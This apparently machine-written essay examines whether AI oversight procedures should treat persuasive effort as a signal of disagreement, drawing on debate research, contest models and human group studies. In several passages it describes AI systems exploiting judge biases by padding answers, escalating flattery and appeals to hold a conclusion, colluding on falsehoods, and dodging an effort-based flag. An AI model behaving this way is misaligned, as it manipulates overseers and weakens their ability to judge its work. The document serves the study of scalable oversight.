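# Persuasive effort as a signal of disagreement in AI oversight deliberations

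## Oversight by deliberation and the argument for flagging persuasive effort

An oversight deliberation is an exchange of arguments, among AI systems, people or both, that ends in a judgment on something an AI has produced or done. The judgment may be about whether to accept an answer, merge a piece of code or let an automated agent go ahead with its plan. Some participants argue harder than others, writing more, citing more and using stronger words, and the same participant may argue much harder at the end than at the start. This persuasive effort might show that good judges would disagree on the question, that the speaker has doubts, that the stakes are high, or merely that training rewarded the speaker for winning arguments. Anyone designing an oversight procedure has to decide whether to reward persuasive effort, ignore it, cap it, penalise it or treat it as a warning.

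### Why overseers rely on argument

AI oversight involves argument because AI systems do work that their overseers cannot check themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal from OpenAI, distinguishes tasks by how hard they are for a person to oversee. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For harder ones, the person could not perform the task but can recognize success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. For tasks that are harder still, the flaws are so subtle that a person cannot tell a good result from a bad one even with an explanation, and needs help finding them. But a supposed flaw may itself be a mistake, and so may the objection to it, and this series of objections naturally leads to a debate.

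Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Working alone, a judge limited to quick checks can settle only easy problems (the class P). With one helper who supplies proofs to check, the same judge can settle problems in the larger class NP. With two perfect opponents who take turns attacking each other's claims, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which contains both classes and which most theorists believe is far larger. They are careful to call this an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

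In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person, a panel or a weaker AI model. In the 2018 version, both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and one side's win is the other's loss. In one example, the systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The exchange follows this one line of objection until neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind, so the judge doesn't need to see every consideration about the two places. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

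In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time and gets twice the space per turn, so that the judge reads as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which a system may learn to sound right without being right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge, and that the chatbot's explanation may be plausible without describing how it reached the answer. Nobody in that conversation is assigned to rebut the chatbot, and Rahman, Issaka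 and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that consultancy could make judges more confident even while they stayed wrong.

A panel of human reviewers can replace the single judge. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one remedy for people's tendency to accept whatever fits their prior beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared panels whose members vote independently with panels whose members talk first, in groups of three to seven. The choice matters here because judges who deliberate also become speakers, and a lone dissenter may argue as hard as either debater did.

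Human time is too scarce for every case, so a model, usually weaker than the debaters, judges in a person's place. AI judges agree with human preferences fairly well overall, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which these judges favoured answers that were longer, appeared in a certain position on the page, or were the judge's own. A debater in training can learn to exploit such errors, for example by padding its answers when the judge favours length. Winning the judge's approval through its mistakes rather than by being right is known as judge hacking.

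*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes software projects in which AI agents write proposed changes and other AI agents review them, sometimes alongside people. Suppose an AI recommends approving a change to a payments program. It cites two passing tests and writes that the change "looks safe to merge". A reviewer objects that two customers paying at the same moment might overwrite each other's records. The AI replies with a message three times as long, which cites six pieces of evidence and says the change "is unquestionably safe". Should the second message make the person with the final say more confident in the change, or less?

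### What counts as persuasive effort

Persuasive effort is what a speaker puts into changing a mind. An observer can measure three parts of it from a transcript.

The simplest measure of persuasive effort is the amount of text and evidence, counted in words, turns and separate facts. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) offers a precedent. It measures how many distinct pieces of information each persuader disclosed and the average length of their messages, separately from whether the persuasion worked.

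Rhetorical intensity is the stylistic part of persuasive effort, such as emphasis, stated certainty and emotional or accusing language. Since the 1960s, communication researchers have studied a similar concept called language intensity, which is roughly how far a speaker's wording departs from a neutral attitude. In their 1979 review, *Three Language Variables in Communication Research*, Bradac, Bowers and Courtright noted that researchers had measured it in different ways. One experiment compared "very bad" with "bad" and "poor", while another compared "sometimes" with "always". These may not be the same quantity, and an automatic intensity score would have the same uncertainty about what it measures.

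Escalation is a rise in one speaker's effort from one turn to the next. Measuring it compares a speaker with itself, so a system's usual wordiness is not mistaken for a sign of alarm. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of 72 business consultants working with GPT-4, a model from 2023. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, the model first piled on statistics. Under further pressure it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, then used a still wider range of appeals, without giving up its original conclusion. The code-review example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

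These parts need not rise together. Bradac and colleagues report an experiment in which people preparing a message for a hostile audience chose less intense words than people addressing a friendly one. A speaker who answers opposition with more facts and calmer language would score higher on amount and lower on intensity, so a measure that added the two might show no change. Some effort also leaves no trace in the wording. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) lists ways AI agents can sway one another without openly arguing, including their choice of sources, repeated citation and silence. The time a speech takes can also be informative. In one of the main debate experiments, Michael and colleagues withheld each debater's latest speech until both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have revealed who was dishonest. They removed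 this trace of effort to keep the test about the arguments.

Effort is different from persuasiveness, which is how far the judge's view moves, though people readily confuse the two. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges gave the same verdict on about 94 to 99 per cent of questions whether they read a full debate or only its opening, so the later rebuttals took effort but rarely changed the verdict. Pressing harder can even backfire. *Correction or Manipulation* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, made fewer concessions when a user's statements were firmer. Persuasiveness is also defined independently of truth. In one experiment in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a model rated messages only on how strongly they made it want to adopt an answer, and was explicitly told not to judge whether the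 answer was right.

The quality of evidence is a separate matter from the effort spent presenting it. Six passing tests that never simulate simultaneous payments are less useful to the reviewer than one that does. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded models' answers to moral dilemmas, then had the models debate those dilemmas in turns of about 200 words. Models won more often when defending their own answers, but an AI judge comparing arguments side by side rated the arguments against those answers as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. Arguments that took equal effort by word count therefore still differed in quality.

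Finally, stating confidence takes almost no effort. "Certainly safe" is two words long, while a careful twenty-page memo may end with a probability of 60 per cent. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives a reason not to rely on such figures. Both sides expected to win debates that only one could win, even when a model faced a copy of itself and the right estimate was 50 per cent. Stated confidence overlaps somewhat with rhetorical intensity, which includes certain-sounding language, but a probability that the speaker reports when asked is better recorded separately.

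### Three things called disagreement

In this subject, "disagreement" can mean that two parties hold different views, that a speaker privately doubts the claim they are defending, or that the evidence is closely balanced. Closely balanced evidence is the usual source of contested judgments, which are questions that competent judges, deciding independently, would answer differently.

Each can occur without the others. The reviewer in the code example might have been looking at an old version of the file, while the new version locks each record during a payment. In that case, the reviewer is sure the change is dangerous, and the AI is sure, in whatever sense the word applies, that it is safe. The parties hold different views, but neither has doubts, and the evidence would convince anyone who opened the right file that the AI is correct. The AI might still present three times as much evidence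 and use firmer language, but this effort would only be a sign of a misunderstanding.

### The argument for a flag

A flag on persuasive effort sends a decision for further checking without counting for or against either side. In the code example, a second engineer might test simultaneous payments before anyone approves the change.

1. Speakers try harder when they meet disagreement or expect it.
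2. They seldom try as hard for other reasons.
3. AI systems behave in the same way.
4. Effort moves judges even when the claim behind it is false.
5. A flag keeps working once participants adapt to it.

Therefore, oversight procedures should flag persuasive effort and not reward it.

The two halves of that conclusion rest on different premises. If effort moves judges regardless of the truth, that is some reason not to reward it, even if everything the argument assumes about disagreement is false. Flagging effort as a sign of disagreement makes sense only if effort is common where there is disagreement and uncommon elsewhere, if this is true of machines as well as people, and if it stays true once the speakers know that somebody is watching for it.

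The first premise is also ambiguous about what "disagreement" means. It is easiest to believe if the word means that the parties hold different views, since people plainly do say more when someone contradicts them. But in the code example the reviewer has already objected in writing, so the overseer learns nothing from a detector that infers the disagreement from the length of the reply. The flag is useful only if effort reveals something not yet on the record: that the evidence is closely balanced, that the speaker has doubts, or that the speaker expects opposition nobody has voiced. These claims are stronger and need their own evidence.

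Some evidence links persuasive effort to doubt. Gal and Rucker (2010), in *When in Doubt, Shout!*, found in three experiments that people put more effort into advocating a closely held belief after their confidence in it had been shaken. Rees (2010), in *When in doubt preach*, quotes their warning that a persistent and enthusiastic advocate may be "boiling over with doubt". Similarly, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) linked needlessly wordy answers to uncertainty in the AI models of the time.

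The premise that speakers seldom try as hard for other reasons seems the weakest. An objection is partly a request for more information, so a longer reply is normal and helpful. Conversations can also run long for mundane reasons. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that discussions between human reviewers and AI agents about AI-written code had 11.8 per cent more exchanges than human reviews of human-written code. In one example, an agent promised actions that it could not carry out. Competition can also motivate effort. Irving and colleagues observe that a player who is behind in the board game Go should start a risky fight, since only winning counts, and they expect a losing debater to gamble in the same way. The debater might search for a subtle argument that proves important, or might lie.

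An AI that learns that long replies trigger a second look can write short ones and persuade through its choice of sources instead. Whether a flag could still work depends on how much of the persuasive effort it can measure and how much the AI gains by avoiding being flagged.

### Two rival views

One rival view is that procedures should reward persuasion. If truth is easier to argue for than falsehood, pushing both sides to be as convincing as possible should favour the side that is right, and a debater who holds back gives the judge less help. Judges' errors lend this view some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) traced most wrong verdicts in their debates to the side with the correct answer arguing poorly, chiefly by choosing bad quotations. A rule that made debaters wary of pressing their case could make such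 errors more common. A flag is not meant as a penalty, but a debater whose wins keep getting held up for checking may well learn to treat it as one.

Irving and colleagues shared the worry that training a system to convince may amount to training it to deceive. But the remedies they considered seemed to make matters worse. If the judge rewarded both debaters for being honest, the two could collude on a consistent falsehood, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it. Debate rewards persuasiveness rather than effort, so a debater who wins with one well-chosen sentence receives the full reward.

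The other rival view is that overseers should ignore persuasive effort and measure disagreement directly. If the worry is that competent judges would disagree, the obvious course is to ask several of them separately and count their verdicts. Irving and colleagues mention two simple versions of this. One is to find out which kinds of question judges cannot decide with confidence, and the other is to ask a judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it is settling. Effort is at best a proxy for what these methods measure.

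The difficulty with human judges is mostly cost, whereas with AI judges it is that their votes are not independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between jurors' errors in juries made up of a single model. For small Qwen3 models it was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that the jurors always erred together. Mixing model families did not restore independence. A unanimous verdict from such a jury is hardly more informative than one juror's vote. Split votes are also hard to interpret. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate* was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of its decisions, which may reflect unreliable jurors more than hard questions.

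Zhang and colleagues go further and remove persuasion from the decision. In their scheme, a claim gains credit only by passing checks that have a known chance of exposing an error. If a conference schedule violates at least one of its ten requirements, checking one at random has at least a one in ten chance of exposing a violation, whatever the AI says in the schedule's defence. If the checker makes no mistakes, the schedule has at most about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of surviving twenty independent checks. Where such checks exist, it is hard to see what a flag on persuasive effort would add. But many of the judgments that people want help with, such as whether a design is prudent or a risk acceptable, are harder to divide into such checks.

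No published experiment appears to have tested the whole flag proposal by comparing deliberations in which high effort triggers a second look with deliberations in which it does not, so the case for it has to rest on evidence for its parts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they had rewritten the speeches of one side, either the one accusing the culprit or the one accusing an innocent suspect, to use jargon, fallacies, an early anchoring claim or extra length. Verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average. Of the four devices, only extra length is straightforwardly persuasive effort, and its estimated effect of 11.1 points had a margin of error that just included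 zero.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. The 88 people who correctly identified the biased side had voted for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. This gives mild support to the idea that drawing attention to a speaker's tactics would protect judges from them. But participants were asked after they had given their verdict, and those who had already decided against a side may simply have been more willing to call it biased.

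## When persuasive effort is a reliable sign

A sign is informative only if it is more common when the thing it points to is present than when it is absent. If an AI wrote a long, emphatic reply to every objection, an overseer would learn nothing from how hard it argued on any one contested decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of decisions are contested, and that speakers show high effort in 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 decisions, speakers would show high effort in 28, of which 12 are contested and 16 are not. A high-effort decision therefore has about a 43 per cent chance of being contested, roughly twice the 20 per cent an overseer would assume before looking at effort.

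Now suppose the speaker has learned in training to win arguments, and shows high effort in 90 per cent of contested decisions and 85 per cent of the rest. The probability that a high-effort decision is contested becomes 0.18/0.86, or about 21 per cent, so the sign is nearly useless. A flag would now catch 18 of the 20 contested decisions instead of 12, but it would send 86 of every 100 decisions for checking.

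An overseer could respond by raising the threshold for what counts as high effort. That works only if this speaker still puts more effort into contested decisions than into easy ones, and it would need some reason to do so.

### Effort in a contest for the verdict

In economics, a contest is a game in which players spend resources they cannot get back, and each player's chance of winning rises with its spending relative to the others'. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) surveys the field, whose most popular model goes back to Gordon Tullock in 1980. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) applies the idea to lawsuits, in which success depends on who is truly at fault and how much effort each side invests. An AI debate has much the same structure.

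In a simple version, two sides spend efforts x and y, and side one wins with probability

f·x^r / (f·x^r + y^r).

The parameter f measures how far the evidence favours side one. At f = 1 the evidence is balanced, and at f = 9 side one wins nine times in ten if both sides make the same effort. The exponent r, at most 1 here, measures how strongly the judge responds to effort. Each side gains V if it wins and loses c for each unit of effort it makes.

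Each side keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For side one, that point comes when V·r·f·x^(r−1)·y^r / (f·x^r + y^r)² equals c. Side two's condition is the same except that x^r·y^(r−1) replaces x^(r−1)·y^r. Both expressions equal c, so x and y must be equal, and substituting one for the other gives the effort of each side:

r·V·f / (c(1 + f)²).

The limit on r matters because, if the judge is more responsive, with r above 1, a side may do best to choose its effort partly at random, which would make its effort a noisier sign. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, prove a general result which implies that, in a single contest, 1 is the highest r that guarantees one stable outcome, with neither side randomising its effort, however unequal the sides' costs.

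With r and c both set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Evidence (f) | Chance that side one wins | Chance that two judges disagree | Effort of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25V |
| 3 | 75% | 37.5% | 0.19V |
| 9 | 90% | 18% | 0.09V |

The chance of disagreement assumes that two judges hear the same arguments and decide independently, each favouring side one with the probability shown, p. They therefore disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Since p equals f/(1 + f), each side's effort is V·p(1 − p), which is half the stake times the chance that the judges disagree. This is about the best result a supporter of the flag could hope for, because it ties effort directly to how contested the judgment is.

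Effort depends on r, V and c as well as f, and an observer sees only the effort. If the stake triples in the nine-to-one case, each side spends 0.27 times the original stake, slightly more than in a balanced case at the original stake. Cutting the cost of arguing by two thirds has the same effect. A more impressionable judge also raises effort. A balanced case before a judge with r = 0.36 draws 0.09V from each side, the same as a nine-to-one case before a judge with r = 1. High effort could therefore mean a close case, a high stake, a low cost of arguing or a judge who is easily swayed.

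An overseer can remove some of this ambiguity by comparing arguments made under the same conditions. V is what the speaker gains by winning, which may differ from what is at stake for everyone else. An AI that earns the same reward for every win has the same V whether it is arguing about a payments program or a spelling correction. If it also faces the same judge each time, differences in its effort would measure the closeness of a case more cleanly than differences between lawyers whose fees and judges vary. Even then, effort would not reveal who is right. The two sides exert equal effort in this model, and the amount is the same whether the case favours side one or side two by nine to one.

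### Close for this judge

The contest model measures uncertainty about a particular judge's verdict, which may differ from how competent judges in general would divide. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) make this clear in *Persuasion as a Contest* by deriving the formula from how a judge might reason. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant pay to gather evidence, and a court uses it to update its belief that the defendant is guilty. For the same money, the side that is right usually finds stronger evidence. The court takes the evidence at face value, without considering how much either side spent on it.

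In the simplest version, the probability that the court finds the defendant guilty equals its final belief in the defendant's guilt. Then f is the product of the odds describing how far the truth helps each side find evidence and the odds describing the court's initial belief. Suppose the truth favours the defendant by nine to one but the court begins nine to one against the defendant. These odds cancel out, so f is 1 and effort peaks in a case that an unprejudiced court would find easy. If the evidence is balanced and the court is equally prejudiced, each side spends only 0.09V, although competent judges might well split on the case.

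This complicates AI oversight, where the judge may be a weaker model with known biases. A debater may argue at unusual length because the question is hard or because the judge starts out on the wrong side. Either is a decent reason for a second look, but the judgment is contested only when the question is hard.

The formula also assumes that the sides are unsure what it will take to convince the court. If the court convicts whenever its belief passes a fixed threshold, and both sides know its initial belief, then one side is certain to win once its evidence is strong enough relative to the other's. Players in such contests generally randomise their effort. An AI that has argued before the same AI judge thousands of times in training may be closer to this situation than to the one the smooth formula describes.

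Skaperdas and Vaidya also note that a court that takes evidence at face value can be misled, because the side that spends more may be wrong. The court in their model never draws conclusions from how hard a side is trying. An overseer using a flag would, and speakers who knew about the flag would be playing a different game from the one the formula describes.

### When close cases draw less effort

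The peak in effort at balanced evidence is also less general than it looks. Contest theorists often describe a discouragement effect, in which a weak player sees little chance of winning and gives up, the strong player relaxes in response, and both put in less effort than evenly matched players would. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise list low effort among the common results of unequal ability. But Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, found that among frequently used models, only the one behind the formula above and its mathematical equivalents fit this description exactly.

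In other models, the favourite and the underdog change their effort in opposite directions as the gap between them grows. Drugov and Ryvkin give an example with evenly spread random shocks to the outcome, in which the stronger player works harder as its advantage grows, the weaker player works less, and total effort is lowest when the two are equal. They also report mixed evidence from sport, where a superstar's presence appears to hurt rivals' performance in golf and chess but improve it in sprinting and swimming. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) describes a variant in which a weaker contestant tries harder against a slightly better opponent and gives up only against a much better one.

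A model built specifically for persuasion poses a bigger problem for the flag. In *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, by Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), each side searches for a single piece of evidence, and more effort raises its chance of finding it, with diminishing returns. When the two sides' evidence would be equally convincing, each side's optimal effort doesn't depend on the other's, so a speaker has no reason to argue harder when an opponent does.

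In this model, the truth makes searching easier for the side that is right, so that side puts in more effort. In one of the paper's examples of diminishing returns, the chance of finding evidence grows with the square root of effort. Suppose also that, at equal effort, each search is nine times as likely to succeed for the side with the truth as for the other. The model's equations then imply that total effort is 64 per cent higher than when the evidence is balanced, and that the side with the truth accounts for almost all of it. A flag on high effort would then mostly pick out easy cases in which the right side was arguing hard. In another of the paper's examples, where returns diminish faster, total effort is again highest when the evidence is balanced. Whether high effort indicates an easy case or a balanced one therefore depends on how quickly the returns to searching diminish, which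 nobody is likely to know for an AI debater.

Skaperdas and colleagues also consider the case where one side's evidence would be more convincing than the other's. When an opponent increases its effort, the side with weaker evidence does best to increase its own, while the side with stronger evidence does best to cut back. If AI speakers behaved like this, escalating in response to an opponent would be a sign of the weaker case. Comparing the two sides' total effort would not show which case was weaker, because either side can end up making more effort.

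*Argumentation Quantity and Quality* (Osório and Luppi, 2019) finds another pattern by assuming that an opponent can turn the weak parts of an argument against the person making it. Let a and b be the shares of the two sides' arguments that are sound, each more than half. When the stakes, V, are equal and each side pays its own costs, the model implies that each side spends (a + b − 1)V/4. If both sides have arguments that are 75 per cent sound, each spends 0.125V. If one side's are 90 per cent sound and the other's 60 per cent, each still spends 0.125V. Effort in this model is therefore a sign of how much sound argument the two sides have in total, but not of how it is divided between them.

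These models make different assumptions, and none of them obviously describes an AI debate correctly. Together, they make it hard to argue that close cases must draw more effort as a matter of logic. Researchers have to measure whether close cases do so for the particular kind of speaker and judge.

### Working harder to convince a colleague

People try to change one another's minds even when they want the same outcome, not only in contests where the two sides want opposite verdicts. Bonomi (2024), in *The Disagreement Dividend*, models colleagues who disagree about whether a project is worth pursuing. In his opening example, Ann, an engineer, and Tom both believe in a new product, while Bob thinks any work on it would be wasted. The work takes place over two periods. If Ann achieves a breakthrough in the first, Bob will see that he was wrong and work on the product in the second, which also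 benefits Ann.

Ann therefore works harder at first with Bob than she would with Tom, who needs no convincing. In an example with invented values, her chance of a breakthrough is 25 per cent with Tom and about 31 per cent with Bob, because of her extra effort. Bob contributes nothing until he changes his mind. When there are two approaches and each colleague believes in a different one, both work harder because each hopes to persuade the other.

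In a later version, *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) lets beliefs vary by degree. If the future matters as much as the present, disagreement changes a worker's effort by the worker's own expected return multiplied by the difference of that return minus the colleague's. If Ann expects a return of 0.2 and Bob expects 0.1 (invented figures), Ann adds 0.02 to her effort and Bob subtracts 0.01 from his. Bob cuts back because he expects any result to disappoint Ann and make her work less. The team as a whole still works harder because Ann's increase is larger than Bob's decrease, but an overseer who took low effort as a sign of agreement would wrongly conclude that Bob agrees with Ann.

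The extra effort depends on the colleagues knowing that they disagree. If each assumed that the other shared their view, Ann would have no reason to work harder for Bob's benefit, and Bonomi finds that the team's expected output would then fall as disagreement grew. Similarly, if a reviewer has doubts about a code change but keeps them private, the AI has no reason to argue harder, so an overseer who flags extra effort would miss the disagreement. But an AI that argues unusually hard before anyone has objected may be expecting an objection.

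Bonomi points to a similar result in earlier models by Che and Kartik (2009) and Van den Steen (2010), where an expert who wants the same thing as the boss may collect more evidence when the boss disagrees. Van den Steen also found that disagreement between a manager and an employee tends to reduce delegation and motivation, so disagreement does not always increase effort.

These models may apply only partly to argument. Ann persuades Bob with a breakthrough, which settles the question, and in the 2025 version colleagues cannot observe one another's effort. In the code example, the equivalent would be the AI running a test with two simultaneous payments. Writing a message three times as long is a different kind of effort, because it can persuade without revealing anything about the code. Ann also gains when Bob comes to agree with her. Bonomi notes in the 2024 version that the incentive to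 persuade fails if each player does better when the other does worse. Two AI systems in a debate are in that position, so neither has any reason to convince the other, and only the judge's disagreement should matter to them. Consultancy is closer to Bonomi's case, since the person who needs convincing also makes the decision. However, a consultant rewarded for winning does not share that person's interest in the right answer.

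### Speaking up only in dissent

Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, describe a group in which effort is, by assumption, a perfect sign of disagreement. Every member wants the group to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. Each member has private evidence, and each piece of it is more likely than not to point to the correct answer. Explaining a piece of evidence to the others takes time and effort. Members can easily find out how the others would vote, but not what evidence they have.

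Under these conditions, a member who agrees with the current majority has nothing to gain by speaking. Dissenters disclose evidence for their own view one piece at a time, and everyone updates their beliefs. Members can change sides as they learn from one another, and may then argue for the position they used to oppose. The deliberation ends when every dissenter either agrees with the majority or has no more useful evidence to disclose.

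Suppose one member of a panel of three holds three facts in favour of approving a code change, and the other two hold one fact each against it. The initial vote is two to one against. The outvoted member discloses one fact, which leaves the other two undecided and swings the majority to approval. Those two are now the dissenters, and one of them discloses a fact against. If only one person speaks at a time, the panel ends up approving the change regardless of the order in which they speak, as it would have if everyone had known all five facts. The member who was initially outvoted needs to disclose only two of their three facts.

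An observer of this panel could be certain from any disclosure that the speaker disagreed with the group at that moment, because disclosure occurs in some cases of dissent and in no others. But a disclosure does not show that the evidence is closely balanced, since a member who starts in the minority with overwhelming evidence will keep speaking for as long as the majority holds out. It also does not show that the group ended up divided, since the disclosures may have brought it to agreement.

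Whether dissenters speak one at a time or all at once affects how well the group decides. Ding and Pivato prove that if only one dissenter speaks in each round, the group reaches the decision it would have made with all the evidence, provided that no two members hold the same evidence, at least one member's evidence is evenly balanced, and the public evidence is balanced or somebody disagrees with it at the start. If all the dissenters speak at once, the proof requires much narrower conditions, including that no more than four members hold evidence that leans one way. In larger groups, simultaneous disclosures can push the public evidence so far in one direction that the members stop too early and settle on the wrong answer. A round with many disclosures can therefore show that many members dissented and also cause the dissent to end.

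All this assumes good faith, meaning that members argue for what they currently believe and stop when they have no disagreement left to resolve. A debater assigned an answer to defend does neither, so its silence or persistence would mean something different. How closely real groups behave like Ding and Pivato's members is an empirical question.

### When text costs almost nothing

Writing a long argument takes time a person could spend on something else, so most people do it only when they have a reason. An AI can write a thousand words in seconds for a tiny amount of money. Judging from the models, this makes it harder to treat an AI's effort as a sign, but it doesn't seem to make the effort meaningless.

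In the contest formula, a lower price per word multiplies effort by the same factor in every case. Suppose that winning is worth 4,000 times as much as a word costs, and r is 1. Each side writes 1,000 words when the evidence is balanced and 360 when it favours one side by nine to one. If the price of a word falls to a tenth, each side writes 10,000 and 3,600 words instead. Close cases still draw almost three times as many words as easy ones, so an overseer who knew the new price could read the sign as before. Similarly, Ding and Pivato's members remain silent when they agree, even if speaking is only a slight burden, because it would bring them no benefit.

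Limits on length are a bigger difficulty. If the procedure in the example allowed at most 1,000 words, then at the lower price both sides would write 1,000 words in balanced and one-sided cases alike, and the word count would carry no information. Fixed turn lengths, as in the debates Carro and colleagues ran, already remove most of this part of effort. The remaining effort is in how a speaker fills the space, for instance how many separate facts it cites or how intense its language is.

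In practice, AI systems often write much less than they could. A model that writes 300 words when another 3,000 would take almost no extra effort is probably not weighing the effort of each word against its chance of winning. The length may instead come from an instruction to be brief or a habit from training, either of which may be unrelated to how close the case is. If so, comparing the model with its own usual behaviour is more promising than comparing it with the formula. An overseer could record how much the model writes on questions with known answers, some contested and some not, and see whether the two groups differ.

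Some kinds of effort remain demanding even for an AI. A test suite may take hours to run, and a request for a confidential file may need somebody's permission. Such effort is not a reliable sign of disagreement just because it is demanding, since a speaker with enough at stake will make it in easy cases too. It is reliable only if it is more worthwhile when there is disagreement than when there is none. Ding and Pivato's members meet this condition because agreement removes their reason to speak, but an AI instructed to defend every recommendation in full has the same reason to speak every time.

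Saying more also has a limited effect on the verdict if Osório and Luppi are right about how judges respond. In their model, a side whose arguments are 60 per cent sound can never have more than a 60 per cent chance of winning, however much it says, because the opponent can use the unsound 40 per cent against it. This limit depends on the opponent finding the weak parts and the judge recognising them. In a consultancy, nobody has the job of finding them, so the limit may not hold.

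## Persuasive effort and disagreement in human groups

Models can explain why people might argue harder over close cases, but testing whether they do requires observation. Researchers have studied people arguing in laboratories, courts, jury rooms and online forums for far longer than they have studied AI systems doing so. Most of their findings concern people who openly hold different views. Far fewer address whether persuasive effort indicates that the evidence is closely balanced, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

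### Why people give reasons

Argumentation theorists have long connected giving reasons with doubt. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst treated argument as a response to a claim that someone doubts or might doubt, and Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs took a similar view of everyday conversation. If someone says a meeting starts at two and a colleague says "fine", neither gives a reason, but if the colleague says "I thought it was three", the first speaker will probably mention the invitation. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarises a more ambitious theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that reasoning evolved to persuade others and defend one's own views rather than to find the truth.

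If these theorists are right, people should give more reasons when someone objects, stop once they have dealt with the objection, and give reasons in advance when they expect one. But people also give reasons when nobody doubts them. A teacher proves a theorem to pupils who already believe it. An engineer writes down why a change is safe so that whoever inherits the code can look it up. An AI agent that has to justify every action in a log is in the engineer's position, and the length of its entries may reflect only the log's template.

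The purpose of a conversation also affects how long it runs. Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, use Douglas Walton's distinction between dialogues in which speakers defend a conclusion and those in which they weigh arguments on both sides to reach one. They describe a 2015 study in which Felton and three colleagues told pupils either to persuade their partner or to reach a consensus. The pupils seeking consensus had longer exchanges about each claim, because they built on one another's arguments and added points in favour of views they opposed. Those trying to persuade tended to make claims and counterarguments without answering what their partner had said. An overseer who treated more turns per claim as a sign of disagreement would have concluded that the pairs seeking consensus disagreed more.

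People may argue more for a view when those around them already share it. Price, Nir and Cappella (2006), in *Normative and Informational Influences in Online Political Discussions*, studied 60 online groups of ordinary citizens discussing the tax plans of George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000. They counted arguments separately from bare statements of opinion. They predicted that people would make more arguments for either plan in groups where others were arguing for it. They report support for the broader idea that a group's prevailing arguments shape what its members say. By contrast, in Ding and Pivato's model, members who agree with the majority stay silent because speaking is a burden and would change nothing. The online groups had no decision to reach, so their members may have been talking for other reasons, such as fitting in.

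### A group facing one dissenter

Schachter (1951), in *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, tested what groups do when one member refuses to agree. According to the textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance*, Schachter set up four kinds of club, two on subjects that interested their members (case studies and films) and two on subjects that did not (editorials and radio). Eight to ten people attended each club's first meeting and had 45 minutes to decide what should happen to Johnny Rocco, a juvenile delinquent guilty of a minor crime. The task was relevant to the case-study and editorial clubs but not to the other two.

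Three members of each club were secretly working for Schachter. One always argued for the option the group most opposed, usually a long jail sentence when the others wanted counselling. Another agreed with the group throughout. The third, known as the slider, disagreed at first and gradually came to agree with the group.

Members said very little to the person who agreed with them. In three of the four kinds of club, they said more and more to the dissenter as the meeting went on. At first they spoke to the slider about as much as to the dissenter, but by the end they spoke to the slider as little as to the person who had always agreed. The slider is some of the best evidence for a link between effort and disagreement, because the people and the case stayed the same while one member's position changed, and the group's effort to persuade that member fell as the disagreement disappeared.

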